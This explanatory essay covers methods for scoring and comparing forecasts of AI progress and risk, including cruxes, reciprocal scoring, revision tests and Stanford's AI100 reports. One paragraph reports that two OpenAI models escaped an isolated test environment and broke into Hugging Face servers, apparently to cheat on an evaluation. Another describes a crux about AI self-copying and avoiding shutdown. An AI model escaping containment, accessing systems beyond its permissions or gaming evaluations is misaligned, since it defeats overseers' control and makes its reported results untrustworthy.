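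Later scoring has also found that people tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow, so he is less likely to have chosen the comparison to flatter himself.

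The scenario *AI 2027* missed in the other direction. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later raised this preliminary figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. These grades test the scenario's predicted pace, but not its more important claim that decisions made during the transition will determine whether humans keep control. That claim could be right even if events run a year or two late, and accurate timing would not confirm it.

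The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, as both groups expect, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. So even when two groups disagree widely on a question, the result may be unlikely to provide much evidence about which group forecasts better.

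### Looking for questions that would divide the camps

Most of the tournament's questions weren't written to explain why people disagreed about AI. In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the result. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group, who were all experts, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters.

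The two groups looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

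A rule of probability helps explain why the figure is so low. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

p = q × p(yes) + (1 − q) × p(no)

Here p is her current forecast of catastrophe, q is the chance she gives to "yes" on the early question, and p(yes) and p(no) are the forecasts she would make after each answer. In the table, the two groups' forecasts for 2100 are real and the other numbers are invented.

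| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" by 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| Forecast for 2100 after "yes" | 26% | 0.6% |
| Forecast for 2100 after "no" | 18% | 0.095% |
| Forecast for 2100 now | 20% | 0.12% |

The sceptics expect the gap to shrink by about 8%, because they think "no" is very likely and that it would bring the concerned group down to 18%. The concerned group expects it to shrink by only 0.5%, because even a "yes" that made the sceptics five times as worried would leave them below 1%. A "yes" would also make the concerned group more worried, widening the gap from about 20 points to 25. Measured as a ratio, though, the gap would narrow, with the concerned group going from 167 times as worried as the sceptics to 43 times. How much a crux would resolve therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

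The table also shows that a good crux is a question on which the groups expect different answers, and whose answer would change at least one group's forecast a lot. Such questions are rare because people who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years.

By Bayes' rule, raising a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence that is about 200 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. No single event before 2030 is likely to be that informative. Five independent events, each three times as probable if catastrophe is coming, would be enough. But events in AI are rarely independent, and a sceptic and a worried expert may not agree that each event is three times as probable.

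Events don't always match the wording of a question. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Infobae reports that they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. A member of the concerned group might count this as nearly a "yes". A sceptic could answer that breaking into a server doesn't show that a system can survive attempts to switch it off. Agreeing on the wording in advance limits such arguments, although people can still disagree about what an event means for 2100.

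The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Part of their disagreement about 2100 may be about timing. If so, evidence about the speed of AI progress should matter more to the sceptics than evidence about whether AI is dangerous in principle. But the question also covered milder outcomes than extinction, so the longer period may explain only some of the agreement.

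### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasts

Cruxes still require an event to happen, but *Reciprocal Scoring*, a 2021 paper by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, proposes a method that doesn't. The method divides forecasters into groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for coming close to another group's median answer. The tournament's organisers used a version of this for questions too distant to score.

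Someone answers a question about 2126 with a probability f, and the other group's median turns out to be m. Her penalty is

(f − m)²

Researchers can calculate this score the same day because it is the Brier score with the other group's median in place of the real outcome. If a forecaster believes that the other group is careful and well informed, her best guess at its answer is whatever careful study of the evidence supports, so she has a reason to do that study herself. Karger and his colleagues tried the method on questions that would soon have real answers and found that it worked about as well as rewarding people for accuracy.

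Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers can go wrong. If everyone expects the others to answer 10% because a well-known survey reported that figure, they will all answer 10% and earn good scores without having thought about the question.

The other danger is an error that all the groups share. Suppose a belief that everyone holds makes each group's median 13 points too low. Chance lowers one group's median by another 2 points and raises a second group's by 1, so the two medians are 15 and 12 points too low. They differ by only 3 points, which looks like good agreement. A shared error of any size cancels out when researchers subtract one median from the other.

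The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how scoring forecasts against those of superforecasters can reward a participant for hiding a better forecast. A participant in 2022 might have thought AI had a 30% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, when superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI did reach it, so her Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.49 if she answered honestly and 0.95 if she copied the superforecasters. If she had been scored against the superforecasters' forecast instead, she would have received 0.08 for answering honestly and 0 for copying.

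For a question about 2126, the main worry is that forecasters may share the same errors, because people who forecast AI read the same papers, use the same models and meet at the same conferences. Organisers can recruit groups that have less in common, such as economists, historians and engineers, but forecasts by people who know little about AI are also a poor benchmark.

Organisers could instead score today's forecast for 2126 against the median forecast of a panel in 2036. Ten more years of evidence might correct some of the beliefs that everyone now shares. The 2036 panel could in turn be scored against one in 2046, and so on until the last panel is scored against the real outcome. Each forecaster would get a result within her career. But a mistaken belief that persisted from panel to panel would go uncorrected until the end.

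### Why revisions shouldn't be predictable

Asking the same question repeatedly is also a way to look for mistakes before the answer is known. Revisions that keep going in the same direction are a warning sign, because today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts (as in the formula for cruxes), so the average revision has to be zero.

A forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise. For example, an event with a constant 1% chance each year has a 63.4% chance of happening in the hundred years from 2026. If nothing happens in the first year, only 99 years remain and the forecast falls to 63.0%. If the event does happen, the forecast jumps to 100%. The forecaster can be 99% sure that her number will fall slightly, but the 1% chance of a large jump makes the expected change zero.

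Median years don't follow this rule. With the same constant risk, the median stays 69 years away as long as nothing has happened, so it moves from 2095 in 2026 to 2096 a year later. A sound forecaster can expect her median year to get later. Researchers testing for predictable revisions should therefore use the probability for a fixed date, such as 2126, even though the median years from surveys get more attention.

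Revisions can also be too large or too small. In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a sound forecaster's probability should move. They measured the uncertainty in a probability p as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, the squares of her revisions should add up to the fall in her uncertainty.

Suppose she moves from 50% to 60% over ten years. Her uncertainty falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. A single ten-point revision also has a square of 0.01. If she instead went up one point every year, her squared revisions would total only 0.001, which would suggest she was absorbing news too slowly. If she reached 60% through nine ten-point revisions, five up and four down, the total would be 0.09, which would suggest she was overreacting to each headline and then reversing herself.

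A single forecaster can fail this test through bad luck, so researchers need many people or many questions. The test also can't identify someone who is stubborn and wrong. A person who always says 50%, for example, passes because they never revise their forecast and their uncertainty never falls. But researchers can use the test to check forecasts for 2126 within a decade or two, which they can't do with any test based on outcomes.

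### Stanford's hundred-year study

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is the longest planned exercise in asking the same questions again. According to AI100, it grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, organised by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The panel's questions proved too large for one study, so Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of researchers to write a report. CRA's *Second Report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a schedule of at least a hundred years. If the study keeps to it, the 23rd report will come out in 2126.

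The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Its panel expected autonomous transport to become commonplace soon. They thought AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, while creating new kinds of work. They found no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought nobody was likely to build machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future.

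The forecast about transport was too early, since people still drive most vehicles ten years later. The forecast about tasks has done better, though it is vague enough to fit most of what has happened to employment since. The forecasts about the city of 2030 can't be fully judged for another four years.

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021. Its panel answered 12 standing questions and two more from workshops (AIhub 2021). The standing questions cover topics such as the prospects for more general AI, AI's greatest dangers, and its effects on social and economic relations. Peter Stone, who then chaired the standing committee, said he expected later panels to re-evaluate the answers every five years (Brown University 2021). The 2016 report had a different structure, so only the 2021 and 2026 reports can be compared directly.

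The 2021 panel thought researchers were still far from fully general AI, although it saw progress towards systems that could handle several kinds of task. It found that AI had not yet greatly affected the economy as a whole. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar quoted by ActuIA, described the first report as very focused on technical progress and the 2021 one as much more concerned with risks.

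Sonenberg and Walsh (2021), who both worked on the project, wrote that the second report made it possible to see where AI was heading, because two points define a line. But two points can't show whether a trend is linear. OpenAI launched ChatGPT fourteen months after the second report, and according to Infobae, the 2026 panel admits that its predecessor didn't foresee it.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led its panel of 12. He said that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021 (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). He was not claiming that AGI had arrived. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, including that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development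 and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

The panel is less definite about jobs. It cites the 19% employment gap for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, the Danish finding of no effect on earnings or hours, and a 2026 study by Anthropic that found slower hiring of young people but no rise in unemployment. The panel can't find AI's impact in macroeconomic data and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Infobae points out that another chapter treats American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of that impact. Forecasters can therefore find support for either answer on whether AI has begun to affect the economy.

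The panel attributes the main advances since 2021 to scaling, the use of ever more data and computation, and thinks this approach is running into limits. According to Infobae, the cost of a leading model rose from about $5 million in 2021 to nearly $500 million in 2026. At that rate, it would reach $50 billion by 2031 and $5 trillion by 2036, so spending can't keep growing this fast for even a decade. The panel expects more efficient algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase.

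The report's last conclusion is that few people predicted today's AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. This is reasonable if the surprises could go either way, since a shortage of data might slow progress or a new method might speed it up. But if the panel means that AI will again be more capable than expected, the panel should raise its forecast now.

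The reports don't give enough detail to show which of these the panel has in mind. The second panel was more worried about risks than the first, and the third thinks risks once seen as science fiction are now emerging. Two revisions would be in the same direction half the time by chance. Each panel also has different members, which may be the only reason their views differ. And because the panels answer in prose, "still far from fully general AI" could mean a 1% chance within five years or a 20% chance, so nobody can calculate how surprised the panel should have been by what happened.

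Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, said he would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders underestimated scaling. His job would have been easier if that panel had attached probabilities to a few events, such as 100 million people using a conversational AI by 2026 and AGI existing by 2100. Readers could have scored the first forecast by now, and the 2026 panel could have shown how much events since 2021 had changed the second.

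The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel collects numerical forecasts, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes it as tracking opinion every month. If the institute keeps asking the same people about AGI before 2100, readers could check by the late 2030s, about sixty years before the forecast falls due, whether the experts' 80% estimate has drifted steadily in one direction.
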